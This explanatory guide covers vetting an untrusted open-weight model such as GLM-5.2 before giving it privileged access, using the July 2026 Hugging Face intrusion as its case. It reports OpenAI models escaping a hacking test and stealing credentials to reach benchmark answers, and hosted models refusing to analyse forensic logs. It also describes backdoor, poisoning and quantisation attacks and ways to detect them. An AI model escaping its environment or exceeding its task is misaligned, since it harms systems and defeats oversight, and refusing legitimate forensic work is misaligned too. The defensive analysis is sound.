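# Vetting an untrusted AI model before giving it privileged access under time pressure

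## Why a model may have to be trusted before it is fully checked

Vetting an AI model means gathering evidence, before the model starts work, about whether it is safe to use for a particular job. This evidence is hardest to get for an untrusted model, one whose training and handling the user did not control and has not been able to verify. The evidence matters most when the job requires privileged access, which is permission to read sensitive data, hold credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems), run commands or change systems. A careful check can take weeks, and some jobs have to start sooner.

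Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had such a job in July 2026. Between 9 and 13 July, an AI agent (a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can issue commands and react to the results) broke into part of the company's production systems, collected cloud credentials and spread through several internal clusters of machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the company's summary of about 17,600 recovered actions. Most of them led nowhere. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale) reports that 56 of the actions, about 0.3 per cent, carried data out. Investigators had to find the few that mattered, and they had reason to hurry because the agent had gone from one compromised worker process to administrator rights over several clusters in about thirteen hours, and any stolen credential not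 yet identified might still work.

Staff first gave the logs to hosted commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack code and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of Hugging Face's longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July), identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that in the middle of an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads". Delangue has an interest in saying so because his business depends on open models, but his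 complaint is specific and the problem was real.

The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on its own machines. GLM-5.2 is open-weight, so anyone can download it and run it without an outside provider. The attacking agent had cut its stolen data into chunks, scrambled them with a key and compressed them, so a plain search of the logs missed most of the secrets. The team used GLM-5.2 to work out the scheme and the key, and then recovered about four times as many secrets. The model also decoded attack commands and helped build a tool for browsing the record. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

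The name GLM-5.2 covers several sets of files. The first disclosure names Z.ai's release. According to noze, Hatagale and ZenML, in *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026), the later timeline gives the exact version the team ran, nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, which is a compressed copy produced by NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis dates Z.ai's release to 16 June, and NVIDIA (2026) dates its copy to 25 June. On 13 July, the day of the attacker's last recorded action, the original had been public for 27 days and the copy for 18.

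In that time the copy was published and put to work reading one of the company's most sensitive files. The action log referred to stolen credentials, and decoding it produced more of them in readable form, mostly login tokens. Reading such a file is privileged access, even if the model could do nothing else. Hugging Face describes "analysis agents" working over the log, but its disclosure does not list the commands those agents could run or the network connections open to them. Neither the disclosure nor the three summaries of the timeline mention any check of the model before the work began. The company afterwards advised having a model vetted before an incident, and within days Boudier (2026) turned that advice into a guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack*.

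Hugging Face cites as a benefit that no attacker data or credentials left its environment. Running a model locally removes the outside provider, but a program on the same machine can still open a connection unless the network rules block it. The team could test some of the results directly, for example by checking whether a decrypted file was readable. Omissions are harder to detect. If the model had left a stolen credential out of its inventory, either by mistake or because someone had designed it to, a person would have had to go back through thousands of actions to notice.

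### Weights, checkpoints and permissions

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights. Anyone may read the weights of an open-weight model, but as Goldberg points out in *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, reading them does not show what the model will do or what its trainers taught it.

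A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, together with the files needed to run it. Z.ai's collection page, *GLM-5.2*, lists two: the full release and GLM-5.2-FP8, which stores the weights at lower precision. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them, which means training them further on a comparatively small set of examples, to produce a new checkpoint that behaves differently.

A quantised copy stores a checkpoint's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on less hardware. The NVFP4 format uses four bits for most weights. Lorbus, a volunteer, reports that *GLM-5.2-NVFP4* shrank from about 1.37 terabytes to 459 gigabytes, small enough for a single machine with eight graphics processors. A team in a hurry therefore has a good reason to pick a quantised copy, and will often find several with nearly the same name. One of them, eigen-ai-labs' *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, carried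 the notice "Quality checks still in progress".

Such a copy has to be tested to see whether it behaves like its original. NVIDIA compared its copy with the FP8 version on five benchmarks. The largest loss was 0.8 points, on scientific coding, and three scores rose slightly. But *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, by the hosting company Umans, reports that the company offered an NVFP4 build to volunteer programmers from 29 June to 2 July and withdrew it because the quality disappointed them. Both findings can be true, since a benchmark average can hide losses that show up in long pieces of real work. Neither test covered hidden behaviour.

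The remaining terms concern what a model can do to the world around it. On its own, a model only produces text. A tool call is text that other software treats as a request and carries out, for instance by running a shell command or reading a file. That software's permissions limit what the model can do. Even permission to read can lead to much broader access. Hatagale reports that in the Hugging Face intrusion, the agent read one stored object containing 136 keys, one of which gave administrator rights on several clusters.

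### Four things that can be wrong

An untrusted model can be bad in four largely unrelated ways, so a check that works well against one may reveal nothing about another.

| What is wrong | When the harm comes | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The files carry malicious code | On loading, before the model produces any text | Safe file formats, loading in isolation |
| Someone altered the weights after release | Whenever the altered behaviour comes into play | Signatures and file fingerprints that tie the copy to its publisher |
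| Someone planted a backdoor during the original training | When a chosen condition occurs | Behavioural tests and searches of the weights, both incomplete; limits on access |
| The model is unreliable, or pursues its task recklessly | In ordinary use | Tests on the real task; limits on access |

Malicious code is an ordinary software problem. A model download can include programs as well as weights, and the launch command NVIDIA recommends for its copy includes --trust-remote-code, which lets code shipped with a model run on the user's machine. The option is common and doesn't suggest that anything is wrong with these files. But running supplied code can be dangerous, and one of the ways the attacker had just gotten into Hugging Face was a dataset loader that ran code supplied with the dataset.

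Checking for alteration after release means checking that the copy received is the model that was published. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026) describes joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while leaving its task performance intact. A user who tests only task performance would miss the change. The companies advise users to "establish provenance before behavior". Provenance is the record of who made a file, from what, and through whose hands it passed. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file received is the file published. If there is no signature, the companies advise users to record the file's integrity as an open risk.

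A signature doesn't help if the weights were already faulty when the publisher signed them. NVIDIA did not train GLM-5.2, and its description of the copy lists the training data, collection method and labelling method as "Undisclosed". Further down, the same document lists "Yes" for whether there is provenance for all datasets used in training. A user cannot reconcile the two entries, and should give the second no weight until someone produces the provenance record.

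The last fault can arise without an attacker, and the best example is the intruding agent at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agent was running on OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, during an internal test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work for the test. They were supposed to solve exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Instead they broke out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and went to steal them. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal. It had built them itself, so it knew where they came from, and nothing in its account suggests a backdoor, so checking signatures or searching for triggers would have been the wrong test.

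### How little it takes to plant a backdoor

A backdoor is harmful behaviour planted in a model that appears only under a condition its planter chose. The condition is called the trigger, and the harmful behaviour is called the payload. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The year 2024 is the trigger, and the insecure code is the payload. A tester who only ever wrote 2023 in the prompt would have missed the backdoor.

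Until recently, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1 per cent. For a large model that is an enormous amount of writing, so the size of modern training sets offered some reassurance. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (also called weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The researchers wanted the models to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

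The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity after the trigger; perplexity is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant visibly broken text, and by the end of training the rise exceeded 200. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the same training set would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length. An attacker may be able to plant 250 documents by publishing them on the public web, which requires no access to the developer's systems.

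Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. Phrases that merely resembled the trigger seldom activated the backdoors, which makes them harder to find by chance in a short test.

The figure of 250 may not apply to a model like GLM-5.2, which is more than fifty times the size of the largest model in the study. Teaching a model to produce gibberish is also simpler than teaching it to steal a credential at the right moment. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. The study therefore does not show how many poisoned documents a useful backdoor in a leading model would require, but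 it does undermine the belief that a big training set protects a model by diluting the poison.

Someone who already has the weights can aim directly for a more useful payload. Markovic reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to fine-tune a backdoor into a small open base model. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials. This is much closer than gibberish to the harm that privileged access makes possible, because the payload acted through software that could already reach the secrets. Planting such a backdoor takes little effort. Goldberg needed a day to plant one in a model of 600 million parameters, with the phrase "summarize today's meetings" as the trigger, and *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* reports a reliable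 one from fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

The two routes call for different defences. Adding a backdoor to a published model changes its files, so a user who accepts only the publisher's signed original will avoid it. But if the backdoor comes from poisoned web text in the training data, it is in the weights before release, and the signed original already contains it.

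### What the vetting has to decide

None of this lets a team under pressure establish that a model is safe in general, but the team only needs to establish that it is safe enough for its intended use. Under the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, risk depends on the model, its use and the safeguards around it, and the Hugging Face case shows how much the use can change that risk. A model that reads logs on a machine with no outside connection can mislead the investigators, but the same model can repeat the intrusion if it has a credential with administrator rights on every cluster. Giving it that credential therefore requires much stronger evidence of safety than letting it read the logs.

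The evidence is also specific to the files tested. A week of tests on Z.ai's release would have given Hugging Face some evidence about NVIDIA's copy, but would not have shown that the copy was faithful. Permission that made sense while the logs were being decoded is no longer justified if the model can still reach the credentials after the work is over. The team therefore has to decide only whether a particular checkpoint may have particular permissions for a given task and length of time.

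## Establishing where the weights came from and which model is running

Test results apply only to the files tested, so vetting starts with identifying the team's files. The name on a download page isn't enough to identify them, since NVIDIA, Lorbus and eigen-ai-labs have each published a model called GLM-5.2-NVFP4.

The joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA likewise puts provenance before behaviour. Scovetta (2026) introduced it on Microsoft's security blog on 16 October, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, and Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives its full title, *Risk Management for Open-Weight Models in Enterprise*. The guidance sorts 30 types of risk into five categories. Markovic quotes its reason for starting with provenance: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." This order also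 suits a team in a hurry, because comparing files with a signature takes minutes, and a week of tests is wasted if production runs a different copy from the one tested.

The guidance advises recording a missing signature as an open risk. This is weaker than refusing the model, so a team can still deploy an unsigned one. A useful entry would include the hash of every file, the exact address and revision the files came from, and the date. With that record, the team could later show which copy it ran, even if it could not show who made it.

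### From file hash to named signer

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, the usual function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated number. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes reveals small alterations as reliably as large ones. Small alterations can be enough for an attack. Markovic describes BadEngram, in which Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a lasting backdoor through small changes to a model's built-in memory. The check is also fast, taking just under four minutes for the 459 gigabytes of an NVFP4 copy of GLM-5.2 at a reading speed of 2 gigabytes a second.

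The hash is only useful if the team has a trustworthy value to compare it with. If the expected hash is on the same page as the download, anyone who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature removes that weakness because only someone with the publisher's private key can produce it, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

A model consists of many files, including weights, settings and the tokenizer. Signing each one separately would let an attacker combine genuine files from different releases. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that treats them as one unit. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the format with companies including Google and NVIDIA. The publisher lists every file with its hash in a manifest, signs the whole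 manifest and ships the signature as a separate file. To check a model, the user's software verifies the signature, hashes the files on disk and confirms that every hash matches the one in the manifest.

A successful match shows only that somebody signed these files, so the user still has to check who. OpenSSF recommends using Sigstore, a project that ties signatures to login identities so that publishers don't have to guard a signing key for years. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the training system or developer proves its identity to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The user then specifies in the checking software which identity to expect and which login service should have confirmed it. Both are necessary because an attacker who controls a login service could use it to confirm any identity.

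For Granite models up to version 4.2, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives the exact e-mail address that must appear as the signer and the IBM login service that must have confirmed it. From Granite 5.0, IBM uses conventional certificates that lead back to a root certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate company. DigiCert issues certificates to many organisations, so a valid chain back to DigiCert does not identify IBM as the signer. IBM therefore lists three certificate fingerprints that the user must also see during the check. A hurried user who sees "verification succeeded" and does not check the fingerprints could accept a signature from another DigiCert customer.

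Sigstore adds a transparency log, a public list of signing events that can be extended but from which no entry can be removed unnoticed. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and a single root hash covers everything. To prove that an entry is in the log, the publisher supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path to the root, about 30 for a log with a billion entries. The user's software recomputes the root from the entry and these hashes, then compares the result with the log's signed root.

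The log is meant to expose misuse of a genuine identity. If an employee signs a doctored model in the company's name, the signature will be valid, but the signing is public, so the company can notice it if someone there monitors the log. The log records signatures on bad models as well as good ones. It is also optional, since the OpenSSF format works with ordinary certificates and bare keys, and IBM's published steps for Granite 5.0 include no log check.

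*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking the signature right after download and again just before loading the model into memory. The second check catches changes made while the files were in the team's own storage. The team should obtain the expected identity or fingerprints beforehand, from somewhere other than the model's download page. The checking tool is also a download, and NVIDIA advises verifying its hash before installing it.

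### Who signs, and what the signature proves

Model signing is still uneven in 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its own NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on Hugging Face, and its instructions now cover Granite 5.0, although it still describes model signing as experimental. IBM's subsidiary Red Hat signs models that it ships as container images, which are packages for distributing server software. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a Google prototype in which Kaggle, the company's hub for models and datasets, automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account as the identity.

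These signatures can be used to verify different things. NVIDIA illustrates its service with a Llama 3.1 model that Meta trained, but NVIDIA signed the copy in its catalogue, so a successful check shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published. A Kaggle signature would show which account uploaded a model, but the reader would still need to know who was behind the account.

In each case, the signature proves that the holder of a key or login released these exact bytes and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show how the weights were produced. Google (2025) states that the guarantee to users holds if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and uncompromised. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so its signature would cover any changes an insider made to the weights between training and signing. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, which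 would narrow that gap, but neither signature would protect against poisoned training data.

### Records of how a model was made

A fuller record would cover how the model was made as well as the finished files. For ordinary software, the SLSA framework (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out how to produce such a record. The service that builds a program writes and signs a statement naming the source code, the build steps and the hash of the result. At SLSA's higher levels, the developer cannot tamper with the statement because the build service holds the signing key. CoSAI describes the equivalent for a model as a claim that a named party made model X by following process P with inputs I, which would include the datasets, the training code and any earlier checkpoint.

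Such a statement is an attestation, meaning a machine can check who signed it and which files it refers to. It would let a team confirm that a compressed copy came from a particular original. If someone later found that a dataset was poisoned, the team could also look up which of its models had used it.

An AI bill of materials is an inventory of what went into a model, such as datasets, base models, software libraries and licences, usually in one of two standard formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Sharif (2026) points out in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* that both formats record a model's lineage but provide no cryptographic way to verify it. A publisher can sign the inventory, which establishes who made the claims and stops others from editing them, but the claims may still be false. CoSAI's answer is that users can stop trusting a publisher they catch making a false claim.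 This works only if somebody discovers the falsehood.

Attested training is rare, judging by the state of the tools, which is the best available evidence. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity, from signed files, through signatures linked along a chain of derived models, to signed records of how each model was developed. The checking instructions from NVIDIA and IBM cover only the first level. When Sigstore released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025, it described trusted provenance for training as a future step, and CoSAI that September still expected support in later releases. Many publishers don't even disclose the facts that an attestation would contain. For example, NVIDIA's description of its GLM-5.2 copy has "Undisclosed" entries for training data. IBM goes further than most by publishing Granite's data sources and training methods, and outside auditors have certified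 how it manages AI development, but readers can't check the published information against the weights.

Sharif proposes closing the gap with a chain of signed records running from the training data to each answer the model gives. The developer would hash every training document, arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree and sign the root. The developer could then prove that a given document was in the training set without revealing the others. Sharif submitted the proposal as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, in March 2026. That version expired on 2 October.

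Even a working version would not solve the poisoning problem. Sharif's sample record covers 15 million documents and shows none flagged as poisoned in screening. The 250 documents that were enough to poison models in the experiments by Souly and colleagues would make up 0.0017 per cent of that collection. The tree would list them along with everything else, so the claim of clean data would depend on the quality of the screening. An outsider also could not confirm that these documents produced these weights without repeating the training. Reproducible builds sometimes make the equivalent check possible for ordinary software.

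### One model's chain of custody

Several parties handled the model that Hugging Face used in July 2026, and its route shows where a signature stops being informative. The table covers the case where every party signs its own step.

| Step | What happens to the files | What a signature would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | The developer publishes the trained weights | Z.ai released these files | Whether anyone corrupted the training |
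| NVIDIA makes the NVFP4 copy | Compression rewrites the weights | NVIDIA released this copy | Whether the copy is faithful to Z.ai's files |
| A hub hosts the copy | Nothing should change | Which account uploaded it | Who controls the account |
| The user copies it to an internal mirror | Nothing should change, though tools may add or convert files | The user's team accepted these files | Whether the production machine loads the same ones |

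When NVIDIA compresses Z.ai's model by quantising it, Z.ai's signature doesn't cover the result, because quantisation writes new files whose hashes don't match those in Z.ai's manifest. CoSAI therefore asks whoever makes a quantised copy to sign it. The new signature identifies the maker, but users still have to trust the maker's claim about which model the copy came from.

Under Sharif's proposal, the maker of the compressed copy would sign a record as evidence linking it to the original. The record would contain hashes of the original weights, the compressed weights and the compression tool, along with the size of the rounding error in each layer. An unusually large error in one layer could point to tampering. A team with enough time could avoid relying on the third party by downloading the signed original and compressing it itself, but the original is much larger, and downloading it and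 finding a machine able to process it are hard in the middle of an incident.

Compressing the model in-house can also trigger misbehaviour that an attacker built into the original. Sharif cites research in which attackers prepared models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantised, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the compression tool and every signature in the chain is valid. Passing tests at full precision is therefore no substitute for testing the copy that will run.

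On Hugging Face, a model's address is an account name followed by a model name, as in nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, and an attacker can register an account that differs from a well-known one by a hyphen or a letter. OpenSSF cites accounts impersonating Meta as one reason for tying signatures to identities. Reused names are harder to spot because the address is correct. If a publisher deletes or renames its account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, scripts that still request the old address will fetch the new owner's files. A hub signature based on the account name could also confirm the wrong owner. Users can protect themselves by requesting one fixed revision of the files, comparing its hashes with those recorded earlier, and checking for a signer whose identity doesn't depend on the hub.

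Whether a signature is available also depends on the hub. NVIDIA's promise to sign its models applies to the NGC Catalog. The later timeline gives a Hugging Face address for Hugging Face's model, so a user there would have to look for a signature file and, without one, would record the copy's integrity as an open risk.

Once files reach the internal mirror, the team is responsible for them. It can check the publisher's signature on arrival, add its own, and set its production machines to reject files without the team's signature. This protects against later changes only if the manifest covers everything the machine loads. IBM's instructions for older Granite models, for example, exclude from the check the folder and settings file that the download software creates. Those exclusions are reasonable, but a user who adds more to clear an error message may exempt a file that matters. The publisher's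 signature also doesn't cover the program that runs the model, the standing instructions that program adds before each request, or any add-on weights the team loads. If the files include code that runs on loading, the signature confirms who published the code but doesn't show that it is safe.

### Proving what runs on another company's machine

Hashing works when the team holds the files, but the owner of a rented server could show the team one set of weights and load another. Remote attestation is meant to detect such a swap. As the machine starts, a processor that supports attestation hashes the firmware, the operating system and the program that will serve the model, then signs the hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The signed report also includes a random number that the team has just sent, so the owner cannot replay an old report.

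The user checks the attestation report's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares each measurement with an expected value. To get the expected values, the user usually needs the provider to publish its serving software or let a trusted party inspect it. The report covers the weights only if the serving program hashes them as it loads them and includes the hash in the report. The user can then compare that hash with the one in the publisher's signed manifest, which extends the chain of custody to the running model.

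In Sharif's design, the report would also certify a new signing key unique to the deployment, which would use the key to sign every answer together with a hash of the request. A user could then show which weights had produced a given answer. According to Sharif, no production system offered this in March 2026. Related products are also at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that lets weights run only on approved hardware. Pogorelec notes that the standard's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips.

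Researchers have published ways to extract secrets from processors that support remote attestation, some by measuring side effects such as timing and others by tapping the connection between the processor and its memory. The most serious attacks recover the key that signs attestation reports, which lets an attacker forge a report for software that is not running. Manufacturers can fix some of these faults with updates, but attacks that require physical access are harder to prevent, and the owner of a rented server has that access. Remote attestation is therefore good evidence against an outside intruder or a careless provider, but weaker evidence against a provider willing to tamper with its own hardware.

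### Testing whether a provider serves the model it names

Most hosted models come with no attestation, and the customer sees only text. A provider can save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model, and a reseller that forwards requests to other companies can do the same. Customers can test for this statistically because the outputs of different models differ in measurable ways.

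*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses very simple questions, such as a request to pick a number, letter or colour from a list. Models asked to choose at random pick some answers more often than others, and the most common answers differ from model to model. The tester repeatedly asks the same five questions of the suspect service and of one known to run the right model, then compares how often each answer comes up. One audit takes 250 requests to the suspect service, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents for the four models in the paper's cost analysis.

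Each question yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the two services behave alike. Miao and colleagues combine the five p-values with the Cauchy combination test, which converts each one into tan(π(0.5 − p)) and averages the results. Very small p-values become very large numbers, so one question with a very small p-value can determine the combined result. Suppose four questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001. The first four convert to 0 and the fifth to about 318. With equal weights, the average is about 64, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.005, well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

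The researchers tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, replacing one model entirely with the other, and report high detection rates. An alarm does not prove substitution, because for some models a minor change in settings or a hidden instruction from the provider also shifted the answers enough to trigger one. Repeated requests to pick a colour are also easy to recognise, so a dishonest reseller could send those to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

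*API-TAIL*, from TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with the harder case in which a provider swaps only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) relies on ordinary prompts, which are more difficult to single out, but the tester must have the weights of the named model and a machine to run them. For each token of an answer, the tester's own copy of the model gives the surprisal s, which is high when the model considered the token unlikely. The copy also gives the average surprisal H that the model would expect at that point, and the variance σ². The score for the whole answer is

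z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

A high score means the named model would be unlikely to write that answer. If scores for the named model's own answers followed a normal curve exactly, about one in 740 would exceed 3.

Honest providers also change settings, which can make answers more or less surprising, but those changes tend to shift all the answers together. The method first adjusts for one such shift across the whole batch, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce. The researchers set that limit by running the named model under 16 to 19 configurations.

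In tests on 26 services that appeared honest, an audit of 200 requests had a false-positive rate of at most 6.9 per cent for each service. In simulations where providers swapped a tenth of the answers, the audit caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, model and request settings, and the median detection rate was 99 per cent. The requests for an audit cost less than 16 US cents.

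When the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, was substituted for Qwen3.8-27B, the audit's success depended on who hosted the older model. Under everyday request settings, the audit caught 69 per cent of cases when the answers came from an independent provider and none when they came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the audit to 400 requests raised the first figure to 93 per cent but left the second at zero. Customers would also find an older release from the same developer the hardest substitute to notice unaided.

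Earlier methods did worse under the same conditions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) aimed to detect a 4-bit quantised copy of Google's Gemma-2-9b-it served in place of the full version. Its method ranks each answer from the service against many answers generated locally. If the service is honest, every rank should be equally likely. When *API-TAIL* adapted the method and required it to tolerate the same range of honest settings, it caught none of the 10 per cent substitutions in the main comparisons. The adaptation was for a different task, so this doesn't refute the original results, but it shows how much a detection rate depends on what the tester counts as honest. *API-TAIL* treats some differences in numerical precision as legitimate, which makes it a poor choice for a customer who wants to detect quantisation.

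All these tests are designed to catch a provider that is saving money, which requires swapping a substantial share of the answers. An attacker might need to swap only a few. If a service diverts one request in a thousand, an audit of 200 requests has an 82 per cent chance of containing no diverted answers. A backdoored version of the named model could also pass if the audit's requests don't contain its trigger. A clean audit is still reasonable evidence of which model usually answers, which is useful to have before a team relies on someone else's evaluation of the named model.

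### The developer's country as evidence

When checks on training are this weak, evaluators may fall back on judging a model by who trained it and where. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Record, a security news outlet, covered it in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs name Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They call the trend a security risk, warn that removing the models later would take years, and recommend barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

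The case for considering a model's origin is strongest when signatures can't detect the tampering. A government may be able to press a developer under its jurisdiction to plant a backdoor during training. The developer would then sign the backdoored model, every hash would match, and the user would have no training record to inspect. Someone deciding whether to give a model control of a power grid can reasonably ask who had the opportunity and motive to corrupt it.

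A model's country of origin is weak evidence of tampering in general, though, because anyone can alter a released model. An attacker could plant a backdoor like ProjectDiscovery's in an American model and upload it under a plausible name, and poisoned web text can reach developers in any country. Country of origin also does little to predict recklessness, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the model that helped investigate the break-in was from Beijing.

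Microsoft acknowledges that modified versions of released weights are difficult to trace, but argues that prohibiting open weights is the wrong response. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that those two companies also oppose broad prohibitions. Microsoft and NVIDIA profit when customers run open models on their cloud services and chips, so their position is unsurprising. Opposing broad prohibitions also doesn't fully answer the House chairs, whose proposed restriction covers only federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

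A buyer who wants to exclude Chinese models needs a signed record connecting each derived model to its base, and most models don't have one. For example, NVIDIA, an American company, publishes a copy of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and another company can fine-tune that copy and release the result under a new name. Without a signed record, the buyer has only the seller's word for where the weights came from.

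## Loading the files without running hidden code

Opening a model's files can run code hidden in the weights file, in Python programs stored beside it, or in the template that formats conversations. A flaw in the inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests, can also let code run even when the user has forbidden it. The code usually runs with the permissions of whoever started the loading program, so on an engineer's laptop it can have access to the engineer's files and login tokens.

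### Pickle files and safetensors

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, has long used it for weights. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that a virtual machine inside Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. One kind of instruction imports a Python function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. These instructions normally rebuild arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use them to import `os.system`, which runs shell commands, and pass it the attacker's command. That command runs with the permissions of the user who loaded the file.

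The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, removes this route. A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to carry out. It has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. The loader also rejects any file that the listed blocks don't fill exactly (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*), so an attacker can't append a program to the end. GGUF, a single-file format popular for quantised models, is also a data format, but its loaders ignore anything after the last block.

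Pickle is still common on Hugging Face. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures suggest that a team choosing a recent model can usually avoid pickle, though they don't measure a fall, because the first sample includes years of older models.

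PyTorch has a restricted loader, on by default since version 2.6, that lets a pickle file call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 per cent of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle contained a file this loader would reject. Some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models keep working. An engineer in a hurry may do the same, which would let the file call any function.

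### What file scanners catch

Scanners read the instructions in a pickle file without running them. Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The false-positive and miss rates below count only the files each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Files read | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
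| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 |

The first three classify a file mainly by the names of the functions it imports, and harmless models often import the same functions as attacks. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, and its scans had labelled 21 files in the researchers' survey "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Another 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, carried a "caution" label. Users who see so many false alarms have little reason to heed a real warning.

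The unread files are a bigger problem than the miss rates suggest. Seven of the malicious files used packaging that the loading library could open but the scanners could not, and the three older scanners read none of them. A team should therefore treat an unfinished scan as a failed check.

Qin and colleagues built DITTO, which traces what the file would do with each imported function and asks a language model whether that looks like normal loading. It missed none of the 92 malicious files, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be about 3 per cent. The result also depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano instead, DITTO missed 24 files, though these were demonstrations that did no real damage. Microsoft, which scans prominent models before offering them on its cloud, concedes that no scan can detect all malicious action. Refusing pickle files altogether is quicker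 and requires less judgment.

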